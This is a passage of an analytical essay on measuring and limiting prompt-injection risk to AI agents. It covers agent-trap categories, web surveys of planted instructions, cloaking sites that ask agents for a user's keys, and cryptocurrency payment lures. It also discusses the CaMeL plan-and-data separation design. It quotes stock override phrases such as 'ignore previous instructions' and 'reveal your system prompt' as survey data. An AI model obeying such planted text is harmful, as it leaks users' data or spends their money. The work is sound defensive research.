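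The formula assumes that the attacker has to choose a text before knowing what the user wants. A reviewer does, but the operator of the price-comparison tool sees each query before replying. Suppose half of users ask for the cheapest hotel and half for the best-reviewed one. One text misleads the agent on 60% of the first kind of request and never on the second, and another text does the reverse. A reviewer has to pick one of these texts and so succeeds 30% of the time, while the operator can match the text to the query and succeed 60% of the time. A test of the tool therefore has to find the attacker's highest success rate for each request and then average those rates. The result is always at least as high as the best average rate from using one text for every request.

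### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Anderson and Needham (1995), in *Programming Satan's Computer*, apply this way of thinking about failure to cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to prove their identities and agree on secret keys. Most protocols have only two to five messages, yet experts kept finding serious errors in well-known ones years after publication. Anderson and Needham blame an opponent who can alter messages at will. They compare writing a protocol to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrast this with the everyday problem of programming Murphy's computer, which Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explains as writing programs that work despite random errors and mistakes.

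One of their examples is a fraud against a large British bank. The bank wanted its cash machines to keep working while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. The machine checked the typed PIN against the one on the strip, but nothing linked that PIN to the account number beside it. A criminal with a card-encoding machine replaced the account number on his own card with someone else's and withdrew that person's money using his own PIN. Random damage to a card would almost never have this effect, because it would have to turn one valid account number into another and leave the rest of the strip readable, so the bank could have tested damaged cards for years without seeing it. The criminal taught the trick to others, and after at least two trials and much bad publicity, the bank moved to fully online processing.

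In another case, the attackers caused a fault that could also happen by chance. When a satellite-television customer stopped paying, the broadcaster sent their decoder a message to disable the viewing card. Attackers replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked this message. If a normal decoder loses one message in 1,000 through interference, one cancelled customer in 1,000 keeps watching for free until the broadcaster tries again, whereas every cancelled customer with the attackers' chip keeps watching. Attacks on satellite television, including this one, cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds.

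Subtler flaws can survive for years. One protocol contained a serious flaw for twelve years before anyone noticed. Another, which Needham himself helped design in 1978, let two people, Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity. In 1995, Lowe noticed that if Alice contacts a dishonest third person, that person can pass her messages on to Bob and convince him that he is talking to Alice. The repair was to put the participants' names in the messages. Honest participants have no reason to relay messages this way, so a long record of normal use is weak evidence that a protocol is safe from attackers.

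Anderson and Needham's opponent controls the network and can alter any message, but he cannot read or forge an encrypted one without the key. In the terms used for agents, his feasible set is every message he can construct without the keys, and the designer has to consider all of them, however strange.

### Traps for agents

Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Traps*, bring this approach to agents. The group, at Google DeepMind, defines a trap as content in a web page or other digital resource that someone has "engineered specifically to misdirect or exploit an interacting AI agent". The definition depends on the purpose of the content and makes no reference to how common it is. They sort traps into six categories by the part of the system that each one targets:

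| Trap | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Instructions in a page's code that a browser does not display |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted or authoritative-sounding wording that tilts the agent's conclusions |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements planted in a document store that the agent searches |
| Behavioural control | Action | Content that makes the agent send private data to an outsider |
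| Systemic | Groups of agents | A false signal that sends many similar agents after the same scarce resource |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising | A harmless-looking technical summary that a non-expert is likely to approve |

A naturalness constraint misses some of the six more than others. Hidden instructions to an agent rarely occur by chance, so *c* is huge for them. But honest marketers often use the slanted wording that Franklin and colleagues describe, such as calling a product "the industry-standard solution". If one hotel page in 20 already contains such wording, an attacker who took over every page would make those pages only 20 times as common. So *c* is at most 20, and a natural test still gives a usable limit, as long as the attacker writes the way honest marketers do. The limit fails if the attacker tries many versions and keeps the one that works best on the agent.

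*AI Agent Traps* is a survey that takes its figures from earlier experiments, and some of those experiments provide weaker evidence than the survey suggests. Franklin and colleagues report that instructions hidden in HTML elements, "such as metadata and aria-label tags", altered a model's summaries in 15–29% of cases. These figures come from *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, in which Verma and Yadav (2025) asked two models to summarise 140 pages containing hidden instructions. Llama 4 Scout followed the instructions on 41 pages and Gemma 9B IT on 22. Verma and Yadav judged success by reading the summaries and counted changes of style, such as a summary of customer reviews written in the voice of a pirate. In their breakdown by technique, every success came from four of the eight hiding places they tried, and aria-labels (descriptions for screen readers) were not among them. The experiment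 shows that hidden text can influence a summary, but neither model had tools it could use to do harm.

Franklin and colleagues give a more reliable figure from *WASP* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on web agents. They say that simple injections partly took over agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but that the attackers' goals were completed far less often. Later attack success rates against undefended agents on the same benchmark range from one in 42 attempts in *Prismata* (2026) to 61.1% for one combination of model and website in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026).

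The categories also differ in how much evidence supports them. In a post on X quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, Franklin wrote that the attacks are not theoretical and that every type has a documented proof of concept. The survey, however, describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as a "more theoretical attack surface" likely to emerge as agents become more common.

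### Pages and tools that change for agents

A reference distribution can miss some traps even when developers build it carefully from real pages. A website can check whether a visitor is a person or an agent and send each a different page, which is called cloaking. A tester who opens the site in an ordinary browser sees only the harmless version, and so does a program that collects pages for a test set, if the site recognises it. The estimated probability of the hostile version is then zero, even if every agent that visits the site receives it.

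Franklin and colleagues say there is evidence that malicious sites can do this, citing Zychlinski's *A Whole New World* (2025). Zychlinski built an internal website that showed people ordinary software documentation. When it detected an agent, it instead asked for a secret key stored on the user's machine as proof of identity. He tested the site on Cursor, a coding agent, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and reports that the attack succeeded in all cases. He does not say how many times he ran each model, and the demonstration involved one site and one agent. It shows that the attack is possible, but not how many real sites use it. Zychlinski lists a large-scale search for such sites as future work.

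Detecting agents, at least, looks easy. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a classifier that told agents, web crawlers and people apart with 100% accuracy, using the timing of their requests, the technical details of their connections and their behaviour on the page. The test covered six agent frameworks on the researchers' own website, and agents that disguise themselves could be harder to recognise. The researchers wanted to help site owners block unwanted scraping, but a hostile owner could use the same signals.

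A tool's operator can make a similar switch by updating the tool, as happened in the email leak that *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports. A developer reading logs from before the update would have had no reason to expect the leak. A search that varied the old replies by delaying them, removing fields or inserting stale data would have tested a version that users were no longer running. The feasible set for a tool's operator therefore has to include any later version of the tool, unless the developer pins the version and checks each update before installing it.

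### Ranking agents by their worst case

The main objection to using the worst case is that it may be equally bad for every agent. An attacker with full control over what an agent reads has much the same power as Lee and colleagues' swerving car, and may be able to make every model fail every time.

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) assume that once an attacker's content enters a model's context, the attacker can make the model output anything. They describe this assumption as deliberately strong but consistent with the evidence that adaptive attacks reliably get past defences that offer no formal guarantee. Under this assumption, replacing one model with another does not change the worst case.

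If likelihood is dropped, the attacker needs other limits. Gilmer and colleagues argue that a threat model is useful only if neither side has a practical method that always wins, so the attacker must be meaningfully restricted but still able to do damage. For agents, the two most natural restrictions are on which channels the attacker can write to and how much an attack costs.

Nikolić and colleagues restrict which parts of a page the attacker can change. The attacker can put any text or image in the parts that the site's owner cannot vouch for, such as reviews, comments and third-party listings, but cannot change the navigation or the owner's own product descriptions. This restriction is enough to separate good agent designs from bad ones, even if all models are equally easy to fool. A shopping agent that uses the site's own filter to find pink shirts never has to read the attacker's text,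 whereas one that reads every review is exposed to it. The worst case therefore depends on what each agent reads, which its developer can control.

The restriction assumes an honest site owner, so it excludes Zychlinski's attack. Nikolić and colleagues defend it by pointing out that 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic, and that most of them are run by established organisations with good reason to protect their own content. They also consider a visit to a malicious site unsafe whatever the agent does. The first argument is about how likely an agent is to meet a dishonest owner, whereas a naturalness constraint is about how likely particular words are to appear. A developer who drops likelihood for the content may therefore still need it to decide which attackers to plan for. The traffic figure is also only a rough guide for agents, which may follow a search result to a site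 that few people visit.

Limiting the attacker's effort can reveal differences between models. Suppose an unlimited attacker can make two AI travel agents fail every time. A tester then allows the attacker only one 500-character review and 100 practice runs. The best text found in those runs misleads the first agent 4% of the time and the second 35% of the time. With 10,000 practice runs, the rates rise to 30% and 90%. The first agent is the better choice with either number of runs, and the developer can report each failure rate with the effort that produced it.

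Considering an attacker's effort and expense also helps testers avoid testing only the most ingenious attacks. Gilmer and colleagues discuss research on subtly altered stop signs that fool self-driving cars, and point out that an attacker could simply knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Anderson and Needham make a similar point about banks and electricity meters, where surveys found that most security failures came from people exploiting mistakes in design and management, so attackers rarely needed to break the encryption. A hotel owner who can mislead an agent with a false refund offer has no reason to pay for thousands of practice runs.

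Even when the attacker is limited, a search usually misses the worst text they could write. Random sampling can overestimate or underestimate a natural failure rate, but an incomplete search for the worst case can only miss failures, so apart from chance variation between runs, it makes the agent look safer than it is. Gilmer and colleagues warn that published robustness scores have this bias, and count 18 proposed defences that later researchers showed to be weaker than their inventors had reported. They suggest checking that an attacker with more access or knowledge does at least as well as a weaker one, since the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one. If the travel agent appears safer against someone who writes both the hotel's listing and its reviews than against someone who writes only the reviews, the tester has not searched hard enough.

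## The case for counting attackers as part of the environment

A worst-case search estimates how much harm an attacker could do, but not how often anyone will try. Researchers can now count some of the attempts, because people plant instructions for AI systems on ordinary public websites. Developers could therefore treat attackers as a hazard of the environment, alongside outages and stale prices. They would estimate how often the agent meets attacks and how often those attacks succeed, then weight attacks accordingly in the overall risk.

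The calculation is a weighted average. If *a* is the attack share, then

total risk = (1 − *a*) × natural risk + *a* × risk under attack.

The *natural risk* is the chance that the agent fails on content no attacker placed, and the *risk under attack* is the chance that it fails on content an attacker placed. Suppose the travel agent fails on one honest hotel page in 100,000 and on 8% of hostile pages. If one page in 100,000 is hostile, ten million page reads will produce about 100 natural failures and 8 failures from attacks. If one page in 100 is hostile, the same number of reads will produce about 99 natural failures and 8,000 failures from attacks.

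These totals help a developer decide what to fix. A month of engineering work might halve either kind of failure. With the lower attack share, halving natural failures prevents 50 and halving attack failures prevents 4. With the higher share, the figures are about 50 and 4,000. A test restricted to natural conditions leaves out attacks, and a worst-case test doesn't compare them with other failures, so a developer can't use either one to decide how to divide the work.

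As with importance sampling, testers need not wait for attacks to appear in a random sample. They can measure the natural risk on honest pages and the risk under attack on hostile ones, then combine the results using *a*, although finding a value for *a* is difficult.

### Counting planted instructions on the web

Khodayari and colleagues report the largest count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and variations on it. Many matches came from tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers separated real instructions from discussions of them, judging similar cases in groups. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in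 Common Crawl as real instructions, on 9,676 pages.

The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 confirmed instances on 11,722 pages. Only the Common Crawl figures are useful for estimating what share of pages contain attacks, because the researchers collected pages from the other two services by searching for the suspicious phrases. The Common Crawl count was 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion, or about 8 per million.

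Those pages belong to just 285 hosts, with an average of 42 instances each. The wording is also repetitive. The researchers grouped the instances from all three sources into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of the instances. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, is a command to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers.

The researchers sorted the instructions by aim, and some instances had more than one:

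| Aim | Instances | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect data | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | If you are an AI, include a certain word in your answer |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | Ignore your instructions and do something else |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
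| Steal data | 13 | Reveal your system prompt |

Much of this comes from website owners opposing programs that copy their content. The site's operator placed about 80% of the instances. Another 20% were in material that others supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.4% were in user contributions such as forum comments. The most dangerous requests were rare. Among the disruptive instructions, 157 contained commands, such as to delete a database or every file on a machine.

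Human visitors to these sites could not see 87% of the instances. About 70% of all instances were in places that browsers do not display, such as comments in the page's code or *response headers*, the technical information that a server sends with a page. The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, they found 2,703 instances concealed by tricks such as matching the text to the background colour, and 236 in plain view. Most of the rest had disappeared.

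Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions work by asking 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each with a different injection. Every model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, while larger and commercial models complied with between 2.4% and 3.4% of the plain-text injections. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, so the model processes it like any other sentence.

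The models complied less often when they received the page's full code (1.1%) or the server's complete response (0.2%). These figures overstate the models' resistance, since 20% to 26% of those trials ended in an error, usually because the input was too long. In six trials across the experiment, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and then obeyed it.

Google published a second survey of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its staff searched monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages for known phrases, used the company's Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. They found harmless pranks, such as an invisible request that AI assistants change their tone, and helpful guidance on summarising a page. Other sites tried to make assistants promote their business or to keep AI agents away, and one lured agents to a page that never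 finished loading.

Google classed two further groups, attempts to steal data and attempts to destroy it, as malicious. It found few attempts at theft, and most of the malicious cases looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. None of the advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025 appeared in significant numbers. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the counts, so this could be a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. At that pace, the number would triple in a year.

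A more recent scan suggests that most text written for AI systems is harmless. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, a study for Signals Corps, which sells security software for agents, Andrews (2026) examined the response headers of 217 million pages from the September 2026 crawl. She found 7,959 sites with headers meant for AI systems, nearly all of which pointed agents to a useful file or tool. Only 30 sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those were pranks. She counted sites rather than pages and examined only headers, so her results can't update the figure of 8 pages per million.

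Attack shares can be far higher in other channels. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* studied résumés sent to employers that sort applicants with language models. According to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, about 1% of the 196,682 résumés contained a hidden injection. That is more than 1,000 times the rate in Common Crawl. Job applicants plausibly have more reason to influence the reader than the owner of a typical web page does. A single attack share for everything an agent reads would hide this difference, so a developer needs an estimate for each channel.

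### What eight pages in a million implies

If the travel agent read ten million pages a month, and injections were as common on them as in Common Crawl, it would encounter about 80 pages containing injections. It would follow about 6 of the planted instructions at the highest compliance rate, 8%, and 2 or 3 at the plain-text rates for larger and commercial models.

Most of these instructions would do little damage. An agent that returns random numbers instead of a hotel price has failed, but the user will probably notice. In the survey, only about one of the 80 affected pages (1%) contained instructions to run a command or reveal secrets. About nine more (11%) were meant to promote something, which is what a dishonest hotel owner would want. Some instructions to AI systems are meant to protect the reader. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens an article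 on prompt injection by telling AI agents not to follow the malicious examples quoted in it. A developer who counts every instruction as an attack will overestimate the danger from these pages.

Other errors push the estimate down. Both surveys searched for familiar phrases, so they could not find attacks that contain none, such as the ticket seller's false promise of a refund. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) shows that such attacks exist outside the laboratory. Four of the six real examples it reproduces contain no instructions, but hide extra skills, job experience or a certificate in text that a person is unlikely to see. Khodayari and colleagues also say that their phrase list may miss disguised injections and those in other languages, and describe their count as a lower bound.

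A survey may also miss sites that use cloaking to show hostile pages only to agents. Andrews's scan found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified its visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. This shows that real servers already distinguish AI bots from other visitors, as cloaking requires, though it doesn't prove that any of them changed their content.

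The largest uncertainty is whether an agent visits the same kinds of pages that Common Crawl collects. The archive records a page once no matter how many visitors it has, and it leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections on the 10,000 most popular sites and comparatively few on air-travel sites, but higher rates on shopping sites and job boards. Because the affected pages are on so few hosts, one agent may never encounter them while another encounters them every day.

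Attackers can also draw agents to their pages. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a site, found by the security company Zscaler, whose owner had filled hidden parts of the page with programming terms so that it would rank higher in search results. An archive would count it as one page, but a coding agent that searched for those terms might open it every time.

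The risk under attack varies, as the attack share does. Andrews placed instructions in headers on her own test site and found that three Claude models running in the coding agent Claude Code ignored them by default, but obeyed them in 7 of 9 runs when the user's request said to follow the site's directions. The test was very small, but it shows that the same agent can have very different risks for two users.

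These measurement problems make the figure of six failures a month very rough, but developers could correct many of them with better samples and logs of the pages that agents visit. A more basic objection is that even an accurate measurement of last month's attacks may predict next month's poorly, because attackers can change their plans.

### Chance and strategy in terrorism risk

Risk analysts had this argument about terrorism long before it arose for AI agents. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted methods that engineers had developed for nuclear reactor accidents. One common version calculates the risk of an attack by multiplying the probability that someone attempts it, the probability that it succeeds, and the damage if it does. Apart from the damage term, this is the second half of the mixture formula, the attack share times the risk under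 attack.

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) examined how a defender should divide a limited budget between sites. They found that the defender should concentrate spending where it reduces the expected damage most if the danger comes from chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site if the danger comes from an opponent.

Suppose, for example, that a defender has £5 million to spend on protecting a harbour and a power station. A disaster would cost £100 million at the harbour and £80 million at the power station. Each £1 million spent on protection cuts the loss by £10 million at the harbour and by £5 million at the power station.

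If the danger is a storm that is equally likely to hit either site, the whole budget should go to the harbour. The loss is then £50 million if the storm hits the harbour and £80 million if it hits the power station, an average of £65 million. An attacker who can see the defences will choose the power station, so the same plan loses £80 million. Spending £3 million on the harbour and £2 million on the power station reduces the loss at either site to £70 million. This is worse against a storm but better against an attacker, who gains nothing by choosing one site over the other.

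A developer deciding which of an agent's channels engineers should work on faces a similar choice. If last year's logs contain attacks only in hotel pages, all the effort should go there under the mixture formula. That is the right decision if where attacks occur doesn't depend on the defenses, but attackers who look for the weakest channel can use the undefended inbox instead.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the use of probabilities for terrorism in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that every probability depends on what the estimator currently knows, for terrorism as much as for natural hazards or engineering failures. A defender does not know when an earthquake will strike or what a terrorist will choose, and can express both kinds of ignorance as probabilities. They considered expected damage a useful first indicator of risk. The argument has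 practical force because anyone who divides a budget between attacks and accidents already judges how likely each one is, and a written estimate at least lets others challenge that judgement.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers act on what they know, which may differ from what the defender knows. In their main example, a terrorist can carry out either attack A, with a 30% chance of success, or attack B, with a 60% chance. Without protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, reducing deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing deaths from either to 200,000.

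The obvious prediction is that the terrorist will choose B, which favors protecting heavily against B. Now suppose the terrorist can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the terrorist uses it. Otherwise the terrorist switches to A, which has a 30% chance of success. Protecting only against B saves an average of 540,000 lives. Protecting lightly against both saves 576,000, made up of 480,000 from cases where the terrorist uses B and 96,000 from cases where the terrorist switches to A and succeeds. The defender's original probabilities were correct, but they led to the worse decision because they didn't account for what the terrorist could learn.

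Attackers of AI agents can often do this kind of research with little effort. A hotel owner can ask a publicly available agent to book a room and see whether a planted sentence changes the result. If the sentence fails, the owner can try another sentence or another channel. A defender who looks only at the attacks that reach real users will not see the failed attempts.

Brown and Cox also show how past success rates can mislead a defender who does not know who made the attempts. They give an invented record of attacks by skilled and ordinary attackers:

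| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| Both together | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for each group, and A has the higher total only because skilled attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only the bottom row will therefore conclude that A is the greater danger. If the defender strengthens the protection against A and the skilled attackers move to B, their success rate will rise from 50% to about 91%.

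The web surveys have the same weakness. Their low compliance rates come from instructions that site owners wrote mostly as pranks or to keep scrapers away, and many of the owners had little reason to check whether the instructions worked. Andrews cites tests that Anthropic ran in 2025 on Claude for Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's protections and 11.2% with them. In the survey by Khodayari and colleagues, commercial models followed the planted instructions in only 0.6% of trials across all four page formats. The models and tasks were different, so the gap can't be attributed to the attackers' effort alone, but it is a reason not to use the survey's rate as the risk from a determined attacker.

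The two sides partly agree. Brown and Cox do not object to modelling an attacker's decisions with probabilities, as long as the model includes what the attacker might learn. They also show that the simple prediction is correct when further research would not change the attacker's choice. A terrorist who would prefer B to A whatever the research revealed will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. By the same reasoning, a measured attack share is most useful for attacks that attackers do not adjust. Many of the instructions injected into web pages may be of this kind, since 66% of the affected Common Crawl pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then.

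### How the attack share responds to agents

Attacks on agents become more attractive as agents gain new abilities, because a successful attack gains the attacker more, whereas an earthquake does not become more likely when a city builds more houses. Google gives this as a reason to expect attacks to grow. Until recently, AI systems often could not carry out a malicious action reliably even after an attacker had taken control of them. They are now more capable, and attackers can use AI to reduce costs. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks.

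Some attacks are already written for agents with particular abilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security company Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Those instructions could work against an agent with a saved payment method, but not against a chatbot that only summarises pages. In Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Forcepoint's researchers also say they found the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

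Attackers may also adjust to the defences they expect. On the site that Zscaler discovered, attackers asked agents to pay a "licence fee" in cryptocurrency. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media he suspected the attackers had kept such payments between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. In Zscaler's tests, 4 of 26 models made the payment. The attackers' account had received some money, but no payment matching the requested amount, so there is no evidence that the page had succeeded against a real user.

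These cases are consistent with an attack share that rises as agents become more useful targets, but none of the surveys measured how the number of attacks changed after agents gained an ability or a defence. Where attackers compete for the same prize, attacks may also become less effective as they spread, which could limit their growth. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking while few others were doing it, but stopped working once it became widespread.

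If the attack share does respond, the mixture formula can misjudge a planned change even when every figure in it is correct today. Suppose the travel agent meets 80 hostile hotel pages a month and fails on 8% of them, or about 6. It would fail on 40% of hostile emails, but nobody has yet attacked it by email. A developer who makes the agent immune to hostile hotel pages expects the 6 failures to disappear. If the attackers send 80 hostile emails a month instead, the agent will fail on 32 of them.

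Assuming a fixed attack share can also undervalue a defence. If better protection makes attacks unprofitable and some attackers give up, failures fall because there are fewer attempts and each is less likely to succeed. The low attack share is then partly a result of the defence, so it is not evidence that the defence is unnecessary. If the developer sees that attacks have become rare and removes the protection to save money, the attacks can return.

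For such cases, Brown and Cox recommend considering a range of attack probabilities and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss across that range is smallest. A developer who does not trust any single value of *a* can also calculate how high *a* would have to be to change a decision. If the travel agent fails on one honest page in 100,000 and on 8% of hostile ones, attacks will cause as many failures as honest pages once about one page in 8,000 is hostile. In Common Crawl, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection of any kind, so the share would have to rise roughly fifteenfold. At the growth rate Google measured for malicious pages over three months, that would take about two and a half years. About one résumé in 100 contains an injection, which is already far above that threshold.

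## The case for limiting what untrusted content can do

Estimates of attack risk depend on how often hostile text makes a model misbehave, but some security researchers would rather not rely on the model's behaviour at all. They assume that no tester can try every hostile text. A 500-character review drawn from an alphabet of 100 characters can take 10<sup>1000</sup> forms, so a million tests would cover almost none of them. These researchers conclude that developers should build agents in which hostile text cannot trigger a harmful action, however the attacker words it.

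Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, show how much a test can miss. On AgentDojo, only 0.2% of 935 planted instructions succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.2 with no added defence. The researchers then added 108 attacks that gave the agent no new task but posed as data it trusts, such as the name of a message's sender, and these succeeded 49.1% of the time. Filters can also miss attacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, argue that inspecting each input for malicious content "invites a fresh evasion for every detector, and guarantees nothing".

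### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two language models, an arrangement that the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and never sees untrusted content. The other reads untrusted content and cannot call tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts fit together:

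1. The *planner* receives the user's request and the tools' descriptions. Before the agent has opened any page or email, the planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python that sets out which tools to call and what to do with the results.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs this program. It calls the tools and stores their replies as variables, whose contents the planner does not see.
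3. When the program needs a fact from free text, the interpreter gives the text to the *reader*, the second model, which returns a value in a fixed form, such as a number or an address.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may see it. A value calculated from other values inherits their records.
5. Before each tool call, a rule that the developer wrote in advance checks the records of the values going into the call, and allows or refuses it.

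Steps 1 to 3 protect against different attacks than steps 4 and 5 do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *control-flow integrity* from *data-flow security*. Control-flow integrity means that the planner alone decides which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted data cannot manipulate the details of those actions or the values on which decisions depend. An attacker who defeats control-flow integrity hijacks the agent's actions, while one who defeats only data-flow security feeds false data to an agent that is still doing its user's task.

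Suppose a review of a Lisbon hotel includes an instruction for AI assistants to forward the traveller's itinerary to a stranger. The plan for the trip has no step that sends email, and the model that reads the review only returns a rating out of ten. However the review is worded, and even if it fools the model completely, the worst result is a wrong rating.

If the user had also asked the agent to email the itinerary to a colleague, the plan would include an email step, and a hostile message in the inbox could supply a false address for the colleague. Fixing the plan in advance does not stop this attack, but the origin check can, because the address carries a record that it came from an email. The developer's rule can then block the agent from sending private data to any address the user did not supply.

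### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Several groups have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL. Without an attack, however, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks, while the rival completed 59.

Garby and colleagues measured the effect of the origin checks separately, running each of the 16 banking tasks three times with GPT-5.2. CaMeL succeeded in 32 of the 48 runs with the checks off and 18 with them on. One attack succeeded in the 240 attacked runs that finished with the checks off, and none succeeded in the 231 that finished with them on. On this benchmark, fixing the plan stopped nearly every attack, and the checks made many tasks fail while adding little security.

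CaMeL's checks matter more against false data. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, CaMeL without checks let through 25% of the attacks that posed as trusted data. At its strictest setting, it let none through but completed only 36.5% of user tasks, while the undefended agent completed 86.5%.

Some of CaMeL's low attack rates also come from runs that stop early. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 attacked CaMeL runs in which both the attack and the user's task failed, and found that 4,706 of them contained at most two tool calls. An attack that needs a third call cannot succeed if the agent stops after two. These runs all used one model, MiniMax-M2.7, which often failed to write a complete program.

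CaMeL reduces task completion less for models that plan better. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, gave five models 112 tasks concerning industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers used no origin rules, so these figures measure only the effect of using a fixed plan.

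Garby and colleagues recovered some of the tasks lost to the checks by allowing exceptions. Before their agent, Randori, reads anything, its planner can allow a particular untrusted value into a protected action. With its checks always on, Randori succeeded in 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Each exception again lets untrusted content influence an action, so the security of this design depends on how sparingly the planner grants exceptions.

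### Rules on combining permissions

Developers can get some of this protection without a special interpreter by restricting what an agent may do in a single session. One widely used rule is to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. An agent with all three can leak the user's secrets, because an attacker can plant text telling it what to collect and where to send it. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Meta's similar "Rule of Two" allows an agent no more than two such abilities in one session unless a person supervises it.

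A developer can check this rule from the list of tools, without testing any text. But the rule is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the travel agent's inbox is both private and untrusted, since anyone can email the user. Under the rule, an unsupervised session that reads the inbox cannot be allowed to send anything out. The rule addresses leaks but doesn't prevent bad purchases. An agent with no access to private messages can still read a fake review and book the wrong hotel.

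*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which Willison quotes on his weblog, describes patterns that limit agents' actions "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". These limits may matter little to a company that needs an agent only to book travel, but a company selling a general assistant gives up some of what its product can do.

### From hostile texts to reachable actions

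With a protected plan, a failure search no longer has to ask which of 10<sup>1000</sup> reviews would make the agent fail. It can ask which actions untrusted data can reach, and the answer is often a short list. For the Lisbon trip, the list might be:

| Action in the plan | What outsiders' content can change |
|---|---|
| Search for flights | Nothing, because the user gave the route and date |
| Search for hotels | The location, which comes from the conference email |
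| Hold a seat | The choice of flight, which depends on the fares returned |
| Confirm a hotel | The choice of hotel, which depends on hotel pages, reviews and the comparison tool |

Sending an email is not on the list, so the tester can skip every attack that requires it. For each remaining action, the tester asks how much harm the worst possible value could do. For example, refusing any final charge above the user's limit of £150 a night caps the loss from a false hotel price, provided the booking service reports the true charge.

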